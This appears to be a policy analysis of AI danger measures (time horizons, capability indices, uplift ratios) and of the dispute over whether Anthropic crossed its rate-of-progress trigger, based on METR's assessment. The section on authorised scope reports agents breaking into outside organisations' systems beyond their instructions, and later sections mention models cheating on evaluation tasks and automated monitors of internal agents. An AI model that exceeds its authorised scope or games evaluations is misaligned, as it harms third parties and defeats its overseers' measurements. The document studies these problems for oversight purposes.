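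The Zero Energy range shows the same difficulty more clearly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, solved it in every completed run. The ECI normally rises by three or four points in that time, only slightly more than the width of the 90% interval around o1's score.

METR's time horizon would have been a better guide to the rate of cyber progress. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months, close to the 4.7 months AISI found for cyber tasks. But METR's readings were already unreliable above 16 hours in May, so they could not have been used to date the step to Critical in September. Specialists who were tracking cyber ability directly did not date it either. CursDeGuvernare reports that progress was faster than AISI forecast, even though the institute kept raising its forecasts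 throughout 2026.

A general index is more useful after one model has reached a dangerous level. If GPT-6 Astra had Critical ability at 167 points, another company whose best score was 161 and rising by 14 points a year could expect to reach 167 in about five months. Models with equal scores can differ in their skills, so the company could use this estimate to decide when to start cyber tests, but not to conclude that its model is dangerous.

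### Automated AI research

METR's tasks are more closely related to AI research than to most other dangers. On AXRP, Rein says METR concentrates on software, cybersecurity and AI research partly because the dangers it worries about most depend on them. Even for AI research, METR does not infer the danger directly from the horizon. In June 2026 it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make it possible to fully automate AI research, although the model's readings ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, which is over a month and a half of human work. A company with a level trigger at one month would have had to decide whether to act on a number that its evaluator did not trust.

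Full automation requires a model to choose problems and judge results as well as carry out well-defined tasks. OpenAI staff told the company that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Researchers working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, while some pretraining specialists said they had developed solutions with the company's coding agent. One of them still trusted his sense of which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this advantage would last.

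OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as the full team without them, each remaining person is about 1.7 times as productive (1 divided by 0.6). This estimate is rough, because it relies on people's opinions and assumes that output is proportional to staff numbers. It still bears more directly on the danger than a horizon does, because it concerns how much agents speed up research. A 1.7-fold gain is also far from full automation, which would let the team give up all its staff.

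A top score on the ECI also doesn't mean that a model can replace a researcher, at least at one research organisation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This result alone doesn't show how many index points separate these models from one that could replace a researcher.

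### Help for a novice in biology

The biological danger that evaluators often test is that AI could enable someone without training to do what otherwise takes a specialist. It depends on a difference between two groups of people:

$$U = \frac{p_{\text{with AI}}}{p_{\text{without AI}}}$$

Here $U$ is the uplift, and the two probabilities are a novice's chances of success with AI and without it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus as those who had only the internet, so $U$ was almost five. AISI checked feasibility in a real laboratory. The finding comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests on more than 30 systems.

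Task length is a poor guide to this kind of help. A specialist might take one minute to answer a question that would stop a beginner for weeks, so a model with a very short horizon could still remove the main obstacle. Laboratory work can also take days without being difficult, because something has to grow. METR's method also deliberately leaves out expertise, which is what the novice lacks.

No one appears to have measured a time horizon for helping novices in biology. The closest measure may be the horizon in METR's July 2025 study for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, some on biology. But answering exam questions is different from guiding a beginner through an experiment. In principle, evaluators could give novices an AI model and find the length of laboratory task, measured by how long it takes an expert, that they complete in half of their attempts. They would need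 a new group of novices for every model, and each attempt at a long task could take weeks.

The uplift ratio also has weaknesses as a trigger. A ratio of five could mean that AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, and the second is far more alarming. The ratio also has a ceiling whenever some people succeed without AI. If 20% do, it can't exceed five. A trigger would therefore have to state both chances. Even then, writing a workable plan is only part of carrying it out.

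### Persuasion

For persuasion, researchers can measure something very close to the harm itself. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from AISI and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

This comparison makes most of the first inference unnecessary. The study measured donations, which cost people money, so its result does not depend on assuming that a high test score would carry over to people's behaviour. The human baseline also makes the result easy to interpret.

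A time horizon would have missed this. A conversation with a canvasser takes about as long whether it succeeds or fails, so its length doesn't indicate how persuasive the canvasser is. The ECI might have risen along with persuasiveness, but no ECI score marks the point at which AI overtakes the professionals.

The second inference remains open. Study participants have agreed to a conversation, whereas a fraudster or a political campaign first has to get a stranger's attention. Getting someone to donate is also different from changing their vote or getting them to hand over a password. The result would justify setting off a trigger defined as "AI persuades better than human experts", but the damage would depend on how widely people use such systems and for what.

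### Staying within authorised scope

These scales all measure what a model can do when asked, not whether it stays within the limits it has been given. In the Hugging Face breach, agents went beyond such limits by breaking into an outside company's systems on their own. ITPro mentions a separate incident in which four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems.

A more capable model can cause less harm than a weaker one if it goes beyond its instructions less often. Suppose one model can break into 90% of the networks it attacks but goes beyond its instructions in one run out of 100,000. A second can break into only 30% but goes beyond its instructions in one run out of 1,000. If every such run leads to an attack, then over a million runs the stronger model would cause about 9 breaches and the weaker one about 300, even though any measure of ability would rank the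 stronger model as more dangerous.

Misconduct appears on METR's scale only as a scoring problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's readings don't show how often the model cheats or whether it would cheat in a company's real systems. For Zero Energy, AISI monitored the models' actions separately to keep them inside the test, but the score records only whether the attack worked. Arena's Alignment Index comes closer to measuring misconduct because it covers unauthorised actions.

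### Dangers nobody has listed

A defender of general measures can accept all of this and reply that a specific test works only for a danger that someone has already thought of. To build the test, someone has to name the danger, explain how the harm would come about, and choose a set of tasks. A general index requires none of these steps. If a model suddenly becomes much better at mathematics, coding and science at once, it has probably also gained abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

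Good evidence supports this reply. Ho and colleagues found that one number accounts for most of the variation in scores on the benchmarks they examined, and AISI found that cyber and software horizons were growing at similar rates. Rein adds that if the methods developers use to improve coding are general, they may transfer to other fields fairly easily.

Witkin, by contrast, thinks we can learn almost nothing from METR's benchmark about whether AI will soon replace many workers or pose catastrophic risks. He is right that no horizon in hours implies either outcome, but "almost nothing" goes too far. A model with a 12-hour horizon can complete multi-step technical work that a model with a 4-minute horizon can't, and several of the dangers above require such work. The longer horizon therefore makes those dangers more plausible, though it doesn't show that any of them has arrived.

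The reply is weaker for abilities that general tests leave out. Most benchmarks in such indices have checkable answers, so a model could become much better at manipulating people, or more willing to ignore its instructions, with little change in its score. A steady index is therefore not evidence that unlisted dangers are absent.

A general warning also has to come early, because searching for dangers takes time. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the ECI normally rises by about six points in five months. If evaluators start building a test when a model reaches a worrying score, they will probably first use it on a considerably stronger model.

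## What happened when a company tied a commitment to its rate of progress?

Anthropic's July 2026 policy made a doubling of the company's rate of progress a trigger for stronger safeguards. Within four months, outside researchers argued that the doubling had already happened, while Anthropic said only that it might be close. The trigger drew attention to a real acceleration, but the measured speed was so close to the threshold that whether it had been crossed could depend on the choice of baseline, models and wording. Anthropic also kept most of the best evidence secret. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that Anthropic has since declared the threshold crossed but has not said what it will do in response.

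### The threshold and its consequences

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

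The words "or expect" allow a forecast to activate the trigger, so Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a full year of measurements. "Plausible" means that nobody has to prove AI is responsible. The baseline ends before AI became a major contributor. Otherwise, if AI doubled the pace and the company adopted the new pace as its baseline, fast progress would soon count as normal.

Using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline also guards against false alarms. Epoch AI attributes the industry's acceleration in 2024 to reasoning models, which had little to do with AI automating research. With a baseline from 2023, a company could have met the speed condition through reasoning models alone, and only the condition about the cause would have prevented a false alarm.

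By the time it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. Neither measure pauses training. Rodriguez describes the required security as strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers. The case for monitoring is that faster development leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next one.

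Anthropic already had some monitoring in place in August. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out. The monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards, and people examined about 50 high-priority cases a week. These numbers don't measure how much misconduct the monitors miss.

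### Anthropic's own assessments

In May, before the July policy, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A rate trigger addresses that objection because it can go off while people are still in charge of the research.

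The next Risk Report came out in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software. Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

There was also a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

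A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so the public statement was accurate if this indicator was right. It was also misleading, because no measurement of AI progress can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The private report cautioned that the estimate could be wrong in either direction, but the company told the public only that the threshold had not been reached.

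The August statement also used a different baseline from the policy. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI, whereas the policy compares progress with an earlier rate. Suppose that new ideas have become harder to find, and that without AI the pace would have fallen to 80% of its old level. If AI then doubles that pace, progress is only 1.6 times as fast as before, and the policy's speed condition is not met. If other inputs are growing instead, progress can double while AI contributes much less than a factor of two.

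In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

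These conclusions are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before the danger is severe. Low risk in July is therefore no evidence that Anthropic was still below it. Delaying the declaration because the models are not yet very dangerous would remove the warning time the threshold is meant to provide.

Anthropic published two more indications in September. Its R&D Automation Index grades the company's AI research work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. Business Today reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August, and that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

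The index is evidence about what caused an acceleration, but it can't measure the acceleration, since speeding up part of the work may barely speed up the whole. Conversely, an assistant that never leads a task may still speed up the whole considerably by letting researchers test many more ideas.

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. That estimate leaves open whether the speed-up had reached two, the trigger level.

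### METR's eleven weeks of access

The main account of the investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

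METR saw far more than an outsider could learn from released models. This included measures of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in different fields, internal forecasts, and records that credited parts of the progress to particular employees. The two Anthropic researchers who knew the most about measuring acceleration met with METR often. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

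Measured by AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

Most of the METR staff on the project shared the judgement, although some disagreement remained. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which carries a German version of METR's summary on uncutnews.ch, explains why a marked acceleration would have surprised METR. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, so other inputs would have to grow enormously to double the pace. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected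 a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's researchers reached a conclusion they had not expected, which counts slightly in METR's favour.

The latest data came from three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, respectively. METR also added an unreleased model from 2022 to the early end of the record.

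METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably had a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why the faster pace lasted. The timing is also consistent with AI as a cause, because the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher told METR that people were finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked.

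Even if the 80% figure is right, whether it would set off a trigger depends on the exact rule. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the added speed, AI alone has raised the pace 1.8 times. A rule that required AI by itself to double the pace would not go off until the overall pace reached 2.25 times the baseline, at the same share. As Cotra describes the policy, progress from all causes has to double, and AI has to be a plausible explanation. METR's estimate supports that second condition, even if the 80% is off by a large margin.

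METR saw no clear limit that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. But its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in its final view. The forecast matters because the trigger includes the words "or expect". If the current speed is close to double and nothing is likely to slow it, expecting a doubling is easier to justify than claiming to have measured one.

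### Evidence outsiders could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions but left the general conclusions in place. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

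Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Publishing it might not have ended the argument, but other specialists could have judged the interpretations for themselves instead of having to trust METR's judgement.

The previous month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but in this case it removed nothing. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report, without the wider access of the November investigation. That access gave METR better evidence, including more that Anthropic did not want to share.

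Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded on 5 November in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show competitors how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

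His argument is strongest for details of training methods. It is weaker for a general breakdown of how much of the acceleration came from causes such as larger staffs, better data or AI assistance, although even that could help a competitor decide where to invest. A reader of the public report can't judge whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to. thezvi suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report, which would let someone other than Anthropic and METR examine the evidence without publishing it.

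Secrecy also distorted the public debate, because critics concentrated on AECI, the most detailed evidence that was public. But Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher quoted by Rodriguez, points out that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the test scores. A convincing criticism of AECI therefore weakens METR's case without refuting it, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

### Had the threshold been crossed?

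Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its work. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* dates the company's public registration statement, a document US companies file before such a sale, to 26 October and an amended version to 2 November. That week, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra wrote on 6 November that, by her reading of METR's report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report.

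The two statements are closer than they seem, because the policy counts expectations, and a company that thinks it may imminently reach double speed is close to expecting it. They differ mainly in how likely a doubling must be before it counts as expected.

The published estimates fall on both sides of the line.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
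| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| AECI, allowing for a one-off jump at Claude Mythos | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

If we treat the interval around 1.9 as a rough probability distribution and ignore the other uncertainties, there is about a 40% chance that the true AECI speed-up is above two. This shows why the index could not settle the dispute. A company would already have acted if its rule required only that a doubling be plausible, but not if it required a best estimate of two. The lowest alternative result, 1.1, looks like an outlier, since Rodriguez reports that almost every version of the analysis gave a speed-up of around two.

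METR's baseline may differ from the policy's. METR compares current progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. Suppose an index rose by 10 points in one year and 16 in the next, and is now rising by 25 points a year. Progress is 1.9 times as fast as the two-year average but only 1.6 times as fast as the better year. Which ratio applies under the policy depends on whether one good year counts as sustained.

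AI's early contributions have the opposite effect, making the measured speed-up too low. If AI assistance had already raised the pace by 10% during the baseline period, a measured speed-up of 1.9 would be about 2.1 relative to progress without AI. The baseline period therefore has to end early enough to exclude AI's influence but last long enough to measure a rate, and these aims conflict when AI's influence grows gradually.

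When METR included all developers' models, its factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is Anthropic catching up. It also suggested that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which would make the rivals' scores the less reliable comparison. A policy about Anthropic's own rate of progress can use Anthropic's own baseline, but the lower figure is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's doubling as industry-wide.

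Toby Ord, the philosopher who also questioned OpenAI's loss curve, interprets the same line of scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. By the table's figures, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as it would have made in 1.9 years at the earlier rate, so on Ord's interpretation, about half a year of that progress would be due to the larger run.

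One objection to this adjustment is that earlier models also gained from larger training runs. If such jumps happen regularly, removing one only from the latest year biases the comparison. METR is confident that growth in training compute did not accelerate, which supports the objection, although total compute can grow steadily while a company concentrates it in a few unusually large models. The internal models extend the trend line beyond Mythos. They are evidence against a jump followed by a return to the old pace, but a jump followed by moderately faster progress is harder to rule out.

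Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, also used public data to check part of the comparison with other companies' models. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. His check gives METR's view some independent support, though public data can't replace the hidden evidence about causes.

The cause is harder to establish because many things changed at once. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and a company growing that fast can buy more of almost every research input, including compute, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* METR addresses this with records of headcount and computing power, which is much better than relying on timing alone. But even if training compute didn't grow faster, other inputs could have, and METR lists unmeasured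 non-AI factors among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

It also lists reasons for the opposite error. Some growth rates had recently risen again, more research tasks may soon be automated, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where growth in benchmark scores has not sped up much even though AI is now helping to solve famous open problems.

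The evidence fits Cotra's reading better than Anthropic's wording in early November. AECI alone does not establish a sustained doubling, but the policy's condition is met if Anthropic observes or expects one and AI is a plausible cause. An evaluator with access to the hidden data put the current speed at about 2x, attributed most of the increase to AI, and saw no clear obstacle to a further increase. Whether Anthropic had already observed a sustained doubling remained arguable, but it was difficult to deny that one should be expected.

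### What doubled progress implies for researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. She treats a model's capability as depending on effective compute, the product of training compute and improvements in algorithms. The growth rates of the two factors add up. If training compute supplies a share $c$ of normal progress and keeps growing at its usual rate, then algorithmic progress must speed up by

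$$\frac{2-c}{1-c}$$

to double the total. With $c$ at one third the result is 2.5, and with $c$ at one half it is 3, which matches her range of about 2.5 to 3. She widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. A speed-up by a factor of 2 to 3 then requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Her rough estimate for today is a factor of ten, with a wide margin of error.

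This is close to the factor of about 12 that Anthropic's employees reported, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The agreement adds only a little support, because the polls were informal and her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. But it does show that employees can feel ten times as productive while the company's models improve only twice as fast, which may seem contradictory.

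In the same model, doubling researchers' effective labour speeds up algorithmic progress by 41% and overall progress by only about 20 to 30%, so "AI has doubled our research output" would be a poor substitute for the policy's threshold. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He used the company's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and assumed that each line was as valuable as before. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, Anthropic's rate of progress could still have been well short of double at the time.

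### Who made the decision

The policy left Anthropic to judge whether it had met its own threshold. Declaring that it had could bring expensive security work and alarm some investors as the company prepared to go public. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on 10 November the company set a price range at which it and existing shareholders would raise up to $64.4 billion.

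But Anthropic also had a motive to advertise the acceleration. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October filing, identifies AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan and adds that the company told investors it would lose to rivals without it. There is no clear evidence that either motive changed the estimate, but an outsider could suspect bias in both directions and had too little evidence to check.

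METR's involvement partly corrected this. METR exposed the difference between the public and private August reports and stated a conclusion that Anthropic had not yet stated publicly. But Anthropic had invited METR, controlled what it could publish and kept the final decision, so METR had no power to declare the threshold crossed.

Just over 16 weeks passed between the models of 15 July and METR's judgement that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. If progress was twice as fast as the baseline, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it would have made in more than seven months at the old rate. An annual review would have been far too slow, and even an eleven-week investigation used up much of the warning time.

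McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed, where it stood relative to the policy, and new steps on safety and security. On 9 November the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one new model. The declaration that Rodriguez describes came in a later share-sale filing. In it, Anthropic cited its current speed and what it expected from its next models, and said it was evaluating the implications. The policy was meant to ensure that the security and monitoring were in place by then, so the declaration also started an argument about whether Anthropic was ready.

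## How should a trigger on an open-ended measure be written?

Much of the November 2026 dispute over Anthropic's threshold was about points its wording left open, such as which baseline to use and how likely a doubling must be before the company "expects" it. People can settle such points more honestly before a measurement arrives, when nobody knows which answer will suit them. Measurement error is harder to deal with, because it can set off the trigger many months early or late.

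### If-then commitments and the fourfold rule

Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment sets out the basic pattern. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The matching protection keeps ordinary users from easily getting this help. The condition describes a danger in words, so the developer still has to decide when to test for it.

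Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, used an open-ended measure, effective compute (training compute times algorithmic gains), to decide when to test for dangerous abilities. The company would repeat its tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute. It would also test at regular intervals, because better fine-tuning and tools can improve a model without another large training run.

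The fourfold rule calls for new tests each time effective compute rises fourfold, rather than at fixed intervals. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold rise takes about seven months. If growth speeds up to a hundredfold a year, it takes half as long, so the tests come twice as often without a change to the rule. But a dangerous ability could appear just after one test and go undetected until the next. The tests therefore have to give a warning on a model with a quarter of the effective compute at which the danger begins. That margin gives about seven months of warning at the slower pace and three and a half at the faster one, though better security takes just as long to build in both cases.

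### A level trigger in numbers

As an illustration, suppose a company has promised to tighten its security when a model's 50% time horizon reaches 40 hours. Its latest reading is 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55. These are METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, with "at least 16" treated as exactly 16. The time until the crossing is

$$m = d \log_2 \frac{T}{h}$$

where $T$ is the threshold, $h$ the current horizon and $d$ the doubling time, here 3.6 months.

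| Value used for the current horizon | Doublings left | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours (lower bound) | 2.2 | in 8.0 months |
| 16 hours (central reading) | 1.3 | in 4.8 months |
| 55 hours (upper bound) | −0.5 | 1.7 months ago |

The dates span almost ten months, and the choice among them depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. A false alarm costs $F$, the price of tightening security too early. A missed alarm costs $M$, the expected harm from tightening it too late. If the chance that the model has already crossed is $p$, acting costs $(1-p)F$ on average and waiting costs $pM$. Acting is cheaper when

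$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The next table shows the dates this rule gives. They are based on the assumptions that the interval can be read as a rough probability distribution, with half the probability on each side of 16 hours, and that its width, measured in doublings, stays the same as the horizon grows.

| Cost of a missed alarm compared with a false one | Act when the chance of having crossed reaches | When that happens |
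|---|---|---|
| 1/39 | 97.5% | in 8.0 months |
| Equal | 50% | in 4.8 months |
| 4 times | 20% | in 2.0 months |
| 9 times | 10% | in 0.6 months |
| 39 times | 2.5% | 1.7 months ago |

A company that waits until the lower bound passes 40 hours is in effect treating a false alarm as 39 times as bad as a missed one, though it may think of this as ordinary scientific caution. That ratio might be reasonable for an extremely expensive, hard-to-reverse step, but it makes little sense for better security, which the company will need soon anyway.

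The company must also allow for the time its preparations take. If the security work takes six months and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the work has to start when the horizon reaches 40 hours divided by $2^{6/3.6}$, or about 12.6 hours. On the central reading of 16 hours, it should have started more than a month ago. If the doubling time is actually seven months, the work can start at about 22 hours, so an error in the doubling time matters as well as an error in the horizon.

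New models can also jump past a threshold. The best reading rose from about 5 hours to 12 in the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A similar jump could take the next model from 25 hours to 60, and a company that tests only finished models would have no reading in between.

### A rate trigger in numbers

A second example is an index that normally rises by 15 points a year. If that rate doubles, the index gains an extra 1.25 points a month, or 3.75 points after three months. If each model's score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2}$, about 2.8 points, so the extra gain after three months is only slightly larger than ordinary noise.

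Suppose the company raises the alarm when the gain exceeds the normal gain by 4.7 points, which noise alone would cause 5% of the time.

| Months since the speed doubled | Extra gain (points) | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.75 | 37% |
| 6 | 7.5 | 84% |
| 9 | 11.25 | 99% |

By the time the company has a good chance of noticing, six months have passed and its models have made as much progress as they normally would in a year. Monthly checks give it more chances to catch the change, but also more chances of a false alarm. Twelve independent checks would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time, though real checks overlap and would do so less often.

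An alarm of this kind shows only that progress has sped up. The company would need a year of data to distinguish double the normal speed from 1.5 times with the same reliability as in the six-month row, and five years to distinguish double from 1.9 times. So no plausible amount of argument about the index could have settled whether Anthropic's measured 1.9 was above or below its threshold.

Lengthening the measurement period improves the estimate of speed more than adding models does. Over six months, using seven models at monthly intervals instead of only the first and last reduces the error in the estimated speed by a fifth. Doubling the period to a year halves the error, even with only two models.

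It helps more to set the trigger below the speed that worries the company. If the trigger requires a measured speed of at least double the normal speed over six months, it has only a 50% chance of firing when the true speed has exactly doubled. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 times the normal speed raises that chance to 91%, with about a 9% chance of a false alarm when the true speed is normal. The words "or expect" in Anthropic's policy serve a similar purpose.

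OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework contains a rate trigger with a much higher threshold. A model reaches the Critical level for AI self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI calls the first a leading indicator and the second a lagging one. In the illustration, progress at five times the normal speed adds an extra 5 points a month, so the company would notice quickly. But after three months at that speed, its models would have improved as much as they normally would in 15 months.

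A model reaches the High level in the same framework if it helps roughly as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. therandomarchivist writes in a personal blog post, *2027*, that OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra High. But OpenAI's overall progress has sped up far less. Since August 2025, its internal index has risen only 2.4 points a year faster than Epoch's usual pace, which adds up to 3 points over 15 months, about one standard error in the illustration. A model can help every researcher a great deal without doubling the company's speed, so a level trigger and a rate trigger for the same danger can give opposite results.

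### What the text has to settle

Past readings show which details can decide whether a trigger goes off.

| Point to settle | How much it has mattered | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Suite version | GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on TH1 and 214 on TH1.1 | Name the suite; before switching, run the same models on both and convert the threshold |
| Success level | Mythos Preview: at least 16 hours at 50%, about 4 hours at 80% | Name one level, and a second in case the first becomes unreadable |
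| Cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours | Calculate the horizon both ways and use the higher figure |
| Unreleased models | Anthropic's speed-up rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added them | Count every model from the day its training ends |

A 40-hour trigger that counted every cheat as a failure would not have gone off for GPT-5.6 Sol, although two of METR's three scoring methods put the model above 40 hours. Using the higher figure when estimates depend on how cheating is scored would avoid this. That figure may overstate a model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task may be unable to solve it honestly, but a company that thinks the figure is wrong can pay for new runs with the loopholes closed.

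Counting unreleased models matters most for automated research, because a company can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it. A trigger that counted only released models would depend on the company's product schedule as much as on its progress.

The choice of evaluator affects both the result and how much others trust it. A company's staff survey is not a good substitute for a measurement. In its May review, METR cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such survey questions. An outside evaluator solves part of the problem but must take steps to stay independent. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of METR's November assessment received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR's updated rules would require someone in that position to withdraw. METR also acknowledged in May that some of its staff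 have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

Companies also still decide for themselves which evaluators get access, although Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. Arranging access takes time too. McCandlish says, in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that Anthropic began the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. A trigger should therefore name the evaluator in advance and specify what data it will see and its right to announce publicly whether the company has crossed the threshold. A company can allow a yes-or-no announcement and still keep its training methods secret.

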